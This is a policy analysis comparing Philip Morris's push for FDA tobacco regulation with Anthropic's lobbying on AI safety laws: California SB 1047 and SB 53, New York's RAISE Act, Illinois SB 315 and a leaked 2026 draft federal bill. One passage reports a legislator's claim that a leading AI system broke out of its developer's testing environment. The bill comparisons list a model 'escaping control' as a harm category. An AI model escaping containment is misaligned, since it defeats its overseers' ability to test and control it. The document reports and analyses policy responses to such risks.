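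Before explaining in detail why it now backed regulation, Philip Morris tested explanations on 12 focus groups. People found it more plausible that the company wanted stable rules, good publicity or milder regulation than that it had moral reasons. A national poll in March 2001 confirmed this, and the company chose to talk mainly about predictability. That month Steve Parrish, a senior vice-president, gave the board a somewhat different account, in which regulation was part of a larger plan for society to accept Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. He also argued that some regulation was inevitable and that the current Republican Congress would write a milder law than a later Democratic one.

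In the March 2001 poll, 50 per cent of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but the figure fell to 35 per cent once people knew that the company supported FDA regulation. This is direct evidence that asking for regulation can improve a firm's image, though the company paid for the poll and the improvement may not have lasted. The company also had reason to know about the risk to the public, because 63 per cent in the same research agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

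Lobbyists also used the polls to argue to Republicans, who disliked regulation in principle, that suburban swing voters wanted it. One poll asked voters to choose between no further regulation, which 53 per cent preferred, and regulating the industry nearly out of existence, which 41 per cent preferred. When it then offered a compromise close to Philip Morris's own proposals, 70 per cent accepted it. A consulting firm proposed a local campaign to improve the company's image "as compared to other tobacco companies", according to SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*.

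### Philip Morris's model bills and its allies in Congress

Philip Morris published a white paper on regulation in March 2001. By then, its law firm had written several drafts of model legislation, and the company had given bill language to members of Congress.

Philip Morris left one clause out of the white paper because it cared about that clause so much. The clause, in a 1965 law on cigarette labels, overrode state labelling rules, and courts had read it as also blocking some lawsuits by smokers. In early 2000 the staff of Senator Bill Frist, a Republican, put a repeal of this protection into a draft bill. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill that contained the repeal.

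The company also provided the kind of free labour that Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy. Representative Tom Davis, another Republican, had introduced a bill that Philip Morris liked. The company's public relations firm appears to have prepared a packet for him with talking points, a letter to recruit co-sponsors, an opinion article and answers to journalists' questions. In the same period, Parrish told the Washington Post that Philip Morris had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it. McDaniel and Malone conclude that the company hid its support to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress.

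Other cigarette makers opposed the bills, and Philip Morris found this useful. One of its lawyers told a congressman that their opposition would "keep the effort from being construed as 'pro-tobacco'".

### Negotiating with health groups

Health groups distrusted the company from the start. In March 2000, days after its announcement, five of them publicly challenged it to back specific legislation and change how it advertised. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Call on Philip Morris to Support Meaningful FDA Regulation* (2000) quotes the head of the American Heart Association as saying the company "must bear the burden of proof". Asking for regulation was easy for the company, so the groups sensibly sought commitments that an unreformed company would be reluctant to make.

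In 2001 the health groups attacked a clause in the Davis bill that would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers. They argued that a company could cite any fall in smoking after a change of ingredients as proof that the FDA had broken the law. The Davis and Frist bills both failed. Scruggs had already concluded that Philip Morris needed Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat. A member of Kennedy's staff had reportedly pointed out that the senator could win the health groups' support and block unwanted amendments from his own party.

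Tobacco farmers were another obstacle. When Scruggs visited a Kentucky warehouse in 2002, some of them wore caps with the slogan "Keep FDA off the Farm!", which Philip Morris had given them a few years before. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes* describes how the company won them over by tying the bill to something they badly wanted, an end to the old subsidy programme.

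Talks over a Senate draft collapsed in October 2003 because health groups thought it gave the FDA too little power. The talks resumed early the next year, and in May 2004 Kennedy, Davis and two colleagues introduced the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Philip Morris and the Campaign both announced "enthusiastic" support. The Senate passed the act by 78 votes to 15 as an amendment to a tax bill, but House negotiators removed the amendment.

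McDaniel and Malone thought it likely that Philip Morris, with its strong connections in Congress, knew the negotiators would do this. But the company kept supporting nearly the same bill for five years, until Congress passed it on 12 June 2009, so its support was probably not just for show. Still, it gained credit for that support before any law passed. After the 2004 failure, an executive said publicly that the company had "partnered" with leading health organisations, and the organisations wrote to demand that it stop using the word.

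### What Philip Morris won and gave up in the text

Health groups changed the bill's text a good deal between 2001 and 2009. The table compares the positions in the company's white paper and internal documents with the Act.

| Subject | Philip Morris's position in 2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to cigarettes | None that spoil the taste for adults or remove all nicotine | The FDA can order out harmful ingredients and cut nicotine, but not to zero |
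| Warnings | Text only, on 25 per cent of the pack | Text and pictures on the top half of the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Companies keep using them | Companies need FDA approval |
| Advertising | Limits only on what children see | The FDA's 1996 limits return, and it can add others to protect public health |
| Reduced-risk cigarettes | The test is the benefit to the individual smoker | The test includes the effect on people who might quit or start |
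| State laws | Existing federal protection stays | States can restrict marketing and sales but cannot set product standards |

Philip Morris's clearest gains were limits on the FDA. The agency can't ban cigarettes, require a prescription for them or raise the minimum buying age above 18 (Congress raised it to 21 in 2019). Before changing a product standard, it has to consider whether manufacturers can meet it and whether smokers might turn to the black market. Glantz and colleagues expected these conditions to give companies grounds for years of lawsuits. The industry also received three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee for tobacco.

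The Act bans strawberry, chocolate and other flavours in cigarettes but exempts menthol, by far the most commercially important flavour. Philip Morris, which helped negotiate the bill, sold menthol cigarettes. But the exemption benefited Lorillard, the maker of Newport, at least as much, even though Lorillard opposed the bill.

Philip Morris gained more from the rules on new products. Cigarettes on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market, while a new one needs the FDA's permission unless it is substantially equivalent to an existing product. Yandle would recognise this as a grandfather clause. It protects every established brand, and the biggest was Philip Morris's Marlboro.

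Congress also tried to stop companies from using FDA regulation to reassure consumers. The Act forbids companies to tell them anything that could suggest that the FDA endorses a product or that regulation makes it less harmful. The chief executive of Altria, Philip Morris's renamed parent company, said he had reservations about such limits on constitutional free speech grounds.

### Why the other cigarette makers objected

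R.J. Reynolds, with about 30 per cent of the market, and Lorillard, with about 8 per cent, said they supported reasonable regulation but opposed this bill. Redhead and Burrows attribute the companies' opposition mainly to the marketing limits. If companies can hardly advertise, smokers choose the brands they already know and can see in the shop, which favours the market leader.

Philip Morris fought the advertising restrictions that states demanded in the 1990s, but by 2003 those restrictions were protecting Marlboro from rival brands. The company now faced a threat from cheap cigarettes such as Bronco and Roger, and uniform manufacturing rules would probably burden their small producers most.

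Philip Morris had 50.4 per cent of the market at the end of 2008. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009) calculated that Altria had spent $83 million of the $155 million that tobacco companies had spent on lobbying since 2003. Some of that money went on other subjects, but Altria, the largest spender, favoured the bill. President Obama presented the bill as a victory over decades of tobacco lobbying when he signed it on 22 June 2009, and Altria called it "an important and historic achievement".

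### Compromise or capitulation

The main cancer, heart and lung charities supported the Act, as did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. *Senate Hearing 110-100* contains statements from dentists, paediatricians, the American Heart Association and Philip Morris's chief executive. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who issued the 1996 rule, called the proposal a strong bill that would significantly advance public health.

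Supporters had a good practical argument, since the Supreme Court had left the FDA with no authority over cigarettes and bills that the company opposed had failed since 1998. The groups had also refused weaker drafts, insisting that a feeble law would be worse than none. The final text included the test they most wanted, the effect on the health of the whole population. Reason's *Philip Morris, Hero of the Anti-Smoking Movement* criticises a column in which Joe Nocera of the New York Times congratulated Kessler, Parrish and Matthew Myers of the Campaign together.

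Some public health researchers thought the bill conceded too much to Philip Morris. Alan Blum, a doctor who had long campaigned against smoking, suggested renaming it the "Marlboro Protection Act". Michael Siegel of Boston University noted that supporters spoke of saving countless lives but never estimated how many. "You cannot count them because they do not exist", he told senators. The FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, warned in 2007 that people might conclude cigarettes were safe, the same effect that Philip Morris had measured in its poll.

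Glantz and colleagues based their objection on earlier bargains. In 1965 health advocates accepted a federal ban on state controls over cigarette advertising in return for warning labels. The warnings were still the weakest in the world 44 years later, and companies used them as a defence when smokers sued. In 1970 advocates helped remove cigarette advertisements from television, which meant broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages. Those messages had affected smoking more than the advertisements had. The health groups' one clear win in Congress, smoke-free flights, came without the industry's consent.

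The critics also thought the bargain was out of date. Its terms came from years when Republicans seemed likely to hold power for a long time, but by 2009 Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. A federal appeals court had also just upheld a ruling that the companies had deceived the public in violation of racketeering law. This is the critics' best point about the final text, though nobody can know whether a tougher bill would have passed. They conceded that some of the limits, including the ban on removing all nicotine, did little harm.

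The dispute also damaged the movement. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* argues that dividing health advocates had been one of the company's aims since a planning exercise in 1996. That account comes from an opponent of the company, but UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* also reports a plan to divide advocates.

### What the Act has done since 2009

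The Act removed flavours other than menthol from cigarettes in 2009 and the word "light" from packs in 2010, though manufacturers replaced the word with colours. American cigarette sales fell by nearly half between 2008 and 2022. But smoking had been falling long before the Act, and higher taxes and the spread of vaping also contributed, so it's hard to credit the law with much of the decline.

The Act did not lock in Philip Morris's share of the cigarette market, which slipped to about 45 per cent by 2025. Its competitors consolidated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015. The Act's barrier to new products may have mattered more for vaping, which the FDA brought under the Act in 2016. Until 2025, every e-cigarette the agency had authorised came from Reynolds, from a subsidiary of Japan Tobacco, or from NJOY, which Altria bought in 2023. Small firms found the applications hard to afford,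 though many sold their products without authorisation.

The FDA's product reviews are themselves disputed. The Act sets a 180-day deadline for them, but Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a huge backlog and routine violations of that deadline. In May 2026, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that officials expected looser rules on new vapes and nicotine pouches to put hundreds more of them on sale. In August an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products, ruling that the agency had unlawfully imposed what amounted to a ban (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). A month later the FDA (2026) announced a review of its application rules, citing a lawsuit in Texas.

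The picture warnings, which even the critics had welcomed, have never reached American cigarette packs. The FDA chose nine in 2011, but manufacturers sued and an appeals court struck them down the next year. The agency issued 11 new ones in March 2020. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* describes the further lawsuits that kept postponing them. In August 2026 another appeals court upheld the delay, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its power to adjust the warnings Congress wrote, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

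Philip Morris stayed out of the first lawsuits against the Act, in which Reynolds, Lorillard and others challenged the marketing limits in 2009 and the warnings in 2011. But in 2015 it joined them in suing over FDA guidance on changes to labels, and in 2020 it filed its own case against the new warning requirement, one of the main rules issued by the regulator it had asked for.

The menthol exemption has lasted because the FDA could not complete a rule to end it. In 2022 the agency proposed to ban menthol cigarettes, which account for more than a third of sales and about 80 per cent of Black smokers' use. Research suggested that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over 40 years. According to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026), the agency received 175,000 comments, and 97 per cent were form letters against the ban. Nearly half the letters used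 the same language as campaigns by Altria or Reynolds.

Mass letter campaigns seldom change a rule, because agencies respond to arguments rather than to the number of comments. But the Biden administration cited the volume of comments when it indefinitely postponed the proposed ban on menthol cigarettes in April 2024. That may have been more an excuse than a reason, since President Biden needed Black voters in an election year, and civil rights and police groups that had received tobacco money were lobbying against the ban. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025.

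In January 2025 the FDA also proposed to cap nicotine in cigarettes at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, roughly 95 per cent below the usual level. The 2009 Act permits this because it forbids only a reduction to zero. Comments stayed open until September 2025, and the proposal gives manufacturers two years to comply after a final rule, so the cap could not take effect before late 2027.

The Act's limits on the FDA explain only part of this record. Courts would probably have reviewed mandatory picture warnings under any statute, and presidents made the decisions on menthol. Still, the critics were right to expect that a law with many procedural conditions would be slow to hurt the industry.

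It is less clear that the company's reputation recovered. McDaniel and Malone (2012), in *The Big Why*, describe its wider search for "corporate social value" as a failure. Philip Morris cited its support for FDA regulation in the racketeering case, but the judge ruled against it and found that it was likely to go on deceiving the public. Unlike the people in the 2001 poll, who had heard one favourable fact about the company, she had years of evidence about its conduct.

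### How a safety-focused firm differs

Philip Morris asked for regulation after decades of misleading people about smoking, whereas a safety-focused firm has talked about the dangers of its technology from the beginning. Cigarettes also kill many of those who use them as intended, while the firm's technology has uses to which few people object, so a law that keeps its products on sale is a smaller concession than a law that protects cigarettes. The firm had no bad reputation to repair when it first asked for regulation, which makes it more likely that its early requests were sincere.

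But a firm that people already trust can avoid the scrutiny Philip Morris faced. Philip Morris had to win over opponents who examined every clause, and it got their support only after four years and after giving up most of its 2001 demands. A trusted firm may negotiate with sympathetic experts, or with nobody, and so keep more of its wording. If it is wrong about what the rule should be, the mistake is then more likely to stay in the final version.

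A law reassures people whatever the firm's motives for backing it. The 63 per cent in Philip Morris's poll were asked about cigarettes and the FDA, but people might also assume that an AI system is safe because a regulator oversees its maker, even if the regulator only receives reports. A company that sells its products partly on their safety would benefit from that belief, whether or not it had sought it.

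Outsiders also know far less about the motives of a safety-focused firm than about those of Philip Morris, whose polls and draft bills became public because lawsuits by state governments forced the industry to open its files. Even those files had gaps. An article for the Cato Institute claims that Philip Morris's staff wrote "large portions of the bill", but when McDaniel and Malone searched in summer 2004, the library held only 115 company documents from 2003 and none from 2004, the two years when the compromise took shape.

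## Anthropic's part in state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's talks with state legislators are mostly private, but two of its letters about a California bill became public in 2024, so anyone can compare the company's requests with what legislators passed.

Anthropic is one of a few *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others. Legislators depend on these companies for facts because much of what a safety law covers happens inside them before a model is released. For example, an early version of the California bill would have required developers to specify their safety tests before they began training a model. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) explained that training can last for months and that nobody can plan every test that far ahead. The legislature moved the requirement to the point of release.

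### SB 1047 and the July letter

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to protect such a model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. It barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, it also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year.

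The version of the bill that Anthropic reviewed in July was stricter. It would have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write safety guidance, and let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate plan even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic did not support this version but promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed.

Anthropic's main request was to replace most enforcement before harm with liability after it. Each developer would decide what its safety plan contained. The state would check only that the plan existed and that the developer followed it and told the truth about it, though the state could still act against an imminent catastrophe. After a disaster, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a developer with a poor plan would be more likely to be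 held liable. Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew the best precautions. Its leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Critics replied that the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $5 billion has good reason to avoid an accident that would cost it $1 billion. If the accident would do $400 billion of damage, the developer still can't lose more than $5 billion, so it will spend far too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but the bill didn't require any. The objection is strongest for the largest disasters, which Anthropic said worried it most.

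### What legislators changed

Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the state could still seek penalties if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore overstated the change when it reported that, at Anthropic's suggestion, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Calvin worked for an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, but Anthropic agreed in August that the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

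The table follows nine of Anthropic's requests through SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. The last column gives a judgement of how granting each request affects a law.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a weak safety plan before harm | Penalties only after harm or under imminent threat | Penalties for breaking one's own plan, not for a weak one | Lighter duty |
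| Courts weigh the plan's quality after a disaster | Included | No such clause | Clearer liability |
| No Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with three of its tasks moved to an existing agency | No new regulator | Lighter duty |
| An agency may raise the threshold for coverage | Agency resets the computing threshold; the $100 million one stays | Only the legislature can change the thresholds | Lighter duty |
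| No rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Deleted | Absent | Better drafting |
| No identity checks on large buyers of computing power | Checks kept | Absent | Lighter duty |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Lighter duty |
| Less precise and reproducible test procedures | Safety plan need not make tests replicable, but records kept before release must | Absent | Mixed |
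| No open-ended category of harm | Category kept | Absent | Better drafting |

The pricing rule had nothing to do with safety, and a vague category of "other grave harms" would have left developers unsure what the law covered. The clause on testing is harder to judge. Anthropic feared that precise testing instructions would lock companies into poor methods, which was reasonable in 2024, but an auditor can't verify much about a test that nobody else can repeat.

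Anthropic's case was weaker on incident reporting and identity checks. It said a 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with an emergency, but financial companies in New York already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and a short first notice is enough. It also said the identity checks duplicated federal requirements, although the main federal rule was still only a proposal.

Anthropic's most consequential request may have been to abolish the Frontier Model Division, where California would have employed people able to question a developer's technical claims. Without such people, legislators have more reason to accept a company's wording. The division would have lacked experience building frontier models, as Anthropic pointed out, and a badly run agency could have done damage.

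Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted. Legislators kept broad protection for whistleblowers and took a stricter approach than before by giving the state power to issue binding rules for auditors. Other companies also asked for changes, and Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

### The August letter and the veto

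On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter signed by Amodei that the bill was now halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It still disliked the rules on auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders.

In the letter, Anthropic said it expected AI systems capable of serious misuse within perhaps one to three years, and thought detailed rules might make sense in two or three. On this timetable, such systems could arrive before the rules, and before the state had hired anyone to write them.

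Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). Anthropic's amendments didn't address this objection, because the company wanted to keep thresholds based on size and cost. This may not have been the governor's decisive reason. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, notes staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Google and Meta also objected, though Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited legislators with improving the text but still saw substantial problems in its basic design.

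### Amodei's account of SB 1047

In December 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X, replying to a safety advocate. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reproduces the whole post in translation. He writes that Anthropic soon concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that every large company hated the bill.

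He says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He asked other developers what worried them and studied how laws had worked in other industries. He also read public choice economics, which treats politicians and lobbyists as self-interested, to see whether the charge of regulatory capture was fair. He concluded that capture was real in some industries but that critics made almost no sense when they used the idea against AI rules.

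Amodei then wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, had lawyers turn one into formal amendments and wrote most of the July letter. This went well beyond an ordinary request for amendments, because a company that would have to obey the law was proposing a new design for it. Afterwards Anthropic tried to soften the other developers' opposition and, in his view, nearly succeeded. But they decided that the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic would not concede more. Amodei called the governor to repeat the company's position. He says that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

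The letters support Amodei's account of what the company proposed, but they don't show that the concessions were necessary, and the governor vetoed the bill despite them. The veto fits Amodei's belief that the bill could not survive without a large company behind it. It also fits the critics' view, because Anthropic had helped weaken the text and then offered only faint praise. Amodei calls the August letter cautious support, but it is more cautious than supportive. A governor who hears from a friendly company that a bill is probably better than nothing may decide to wait for a better one.

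He also thinks safety advocates helped create the coalition that opposed AI rules in 2025 and 2026, by promoting a bill that was too strong and turning the argument into a fight between camps. That may be partly right, but companies and investors with billions at stake would probably have organised anyway.

### SB 53 and the stronger draft

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had assembled. Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their tests for catastrophic risk, and regularly report to the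 state on the risks of models they use internally. The law forbids misleading statements about these risks and protects whistleblowers.

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, it said that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The legislature agreed that the major developers had established published frameworks as best practice, but found that not all of them reported enough. The law added penalties, a duty to report incidents and reports on internal models. Anthropic argued for making voluntary practice compulsory because competition might otherwise push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. That is a good argument, but making existing practice compulsory also required less new work from Anthropic than from a rival that had no framework.

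A developer still decides how demanding its framework is, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reported that Anthropic was the first major company to release its compliance plan, and quoted its claim that commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly". That claim is accurate, but a company may still abandon its commitments openly. SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which staff of the California Assembly had listed among that bill's main provisions.

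Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic backed a watered-down law. He says the company had earlier produced a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large developer would not oppose it. Neither the statute's findings, which credit the expert group, nor Anthropic's endorsement mentions such a draft. Without its text, outsiders can't tell which duties it would have added.

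Some circumstantial evidence supports him. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detail about developers' tests, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The last request was a change from 2024, when it wanted an agency that could only narrow the law's coverage. Early in September 2025, legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits. OpenAI opposed SB 53, while Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature, which fits the story of a compromise with one more company.

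But in the same endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year, and the law contains much of what Anthropic had failed to get in 2024, most clearly the 15-day deadline. Other companies wanted many of the same provisions, so their presence in the law alone doesn't prove that Anthropic's lobbying produced them.

The Trump administration made the opposite complaint. According to The Decoder, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and of harming start-ups with exaggerated warnings. Amodei answered that SB 53 spared smaller companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, discusses the $500 million exemptions in the California and New York laws and the objection that start-ups still bear costs. Some do, but SB 53 is a poor way to shut out small competitors,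 because it places no direct duties on a start-up that never trains a model at the scale the law covers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required safety plans and incident reports from companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, said publicly that the company had given feedback but still had concerns. He objected to unclear definitions, a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the lack of a chance to correct a faulty plan before enforcement. He also said that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations threatened smaller companies.

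Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, called parts of this criticism misleading. He pointed out that no small company spent $100 million on training and that courts reserve the largest fines for severe violations. He thought that letting companies correct violations before being penalized would leave the law with almost no force. Bores had the better argument on small companies, but Clark's complaint about definitions was fairer, since a company that can't tell what counts as an incident will report too much or too little.

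Some safety advocates thought Clark's comments so damaging that they urged staff working on Anthropic's models to resign. Clark had not formally opposed the bill, though, while industry groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic welcomed the result.

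### Money and the fight over federal limits

Anthropic and its competitors also fought over whether states should make such laws at all. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In a newspaper article quoted by Quartz, Amodei called the plan "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. OpenAI, Google and Meta have supported federal limits on state AI laws, so Anthropic stood apart on this question, though Amodei now concedes that the preemption clause in Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill was too broad.

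Political spending was divided in a similar way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, the committee that favours lighter regulation, and Meta put tens of millions of dollars into each of two committees of its own. Leading the Future made Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, its first target. Anthropic's head of policy had criticised Bores's bill the year before, but the company helped to pay for his defence. It had given $20 million to Public First, and a committee tied to that group spent money to support him.

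### Illinois and the other states

Illinois went further than California, which requires no audits of AI models. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reported that Governor JB Pritzker had signed SB 315 in July, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it before the legislature passed it in May. Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key part in what he considers the strongest such law in the country. The audit requirement makes his ranking plausible, but Anthropic's "key part" is harder to confirm, since OpenAI also backed the bill and an endorsement doesn't show who supplied the wording.

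The endorsement shows that Anthropic's position had moved. In 2024 it worried that badly designed audits would distract companies from safety, and two years later it supported mandatory audits. Amodei explains that AI and the political climate had both changed enough to justify going beyond transparency. This roughly matches the timetable in the August 2024 letter, which counts in the company's favour.

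Amodei also says that SB 53's passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. At least one of these efforts failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state Senate after a letter from the Trump administration. Amodei believes that Anthropic's willingness to back such bills is part of the reason some parts of government have been hostile to it.

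*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes how Google has helped write state chatbot laws while seeking wording that would exempt some of its main products. By comparison, Anthropic's 2024 requests would have reduced the duties of every frontier developer, including Anthropic, but none would have exempted its own models from the law.

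## Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026

Anthropic wrote its own draft federal bill, whereas in California it asked for changes to a senator's bill. The House of Representatives already had another bill on the same subject.

### From the June framework to the December post

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law. Until then the company had mostly backed transparency laws such as SB 53. The framework also called for compulsory testing and audits, and a way for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. In his December post on X, which the Chinese news site ifeng translated, Amodei says that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support such measures and that nobody had pressed it to.

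On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on AI. According to Roll Call (2026), it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the most advanced models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

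Pressure for a law was growing. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026) that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. By September, senators also had a bipartisan draft. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving staff comments on it, although the public had not seen the text.

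Anthropic sent its own draft to a small number of congressional offices. The leaked copy is marked as last edited on 29 September. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson then said the draft represented the framework's proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Safety advocates attacked the text over the weekend, and Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then promised to revise its wording on preemption.

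A few days later Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing an AI bill until disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The headline did not explain the disagreements. If the report was right, Anthropic's objections influenced the Senate regardless of the status of its own draft.

### The three texts side by side

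*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the leaked text. The draft is 37 pages long, is marked privileged and confidential, has no sponsor and never mentions Anthropic. The findings section is empty, the short title has three versions, and penalty amounts are blank or in brackets. The table compares the draft with SB 53, which is already law, and with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as introduced. The last column also draws on the accounts by Hashim and Stanciuc.

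| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁵ calculations |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures; to block a model, the risk must be present or impending | Same figures; the risk must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
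| Who can block a model | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| Proof needed | None, as there is no such power | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with reasons | A detailed case from Commerce, separate from the evaluator's findings |
| Court deference | Does not arise | High: a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | None, either to Commerce or to the evaluators |
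| Evaluators' licensing | No evaluators required | Commerce licenses them and must find them independent of the industry | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Does not arise | The developer hires them, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce writes | The developer may pay them, but not according to the result |
| State laws | Does not arise | Overrides state duties on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Overrides the same three kinds, and stops states from suspending a model over such risks |
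| Updating the standards | Only the legislature can change the thresholds | Commerce sets minimum standards and reviews them yearly, but can only raise the coverage thresholds | Only Congress |

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all use the same harm figures, so the figures can't explain why critics preferred the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must study and report, while the two federal texts also use them to decide when the government may step in. A figure that suits a reporting duty may be too high for an emergency power, since officials would have to wait for a danger to more than 50 people.

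The larger difference is in what happens to the model during a dispute. If an evaluator concludes that a model already on sale could help someone release a biological weapon within weeks, the evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department under either federal text.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then order the developer to stop, and the order would take effect on delivery. The Secretary would first have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce would run the hearing itself, and would have to show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days. In the meantime, courts could lift the order only on constitutional grounds. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and need new findings for each renewal.

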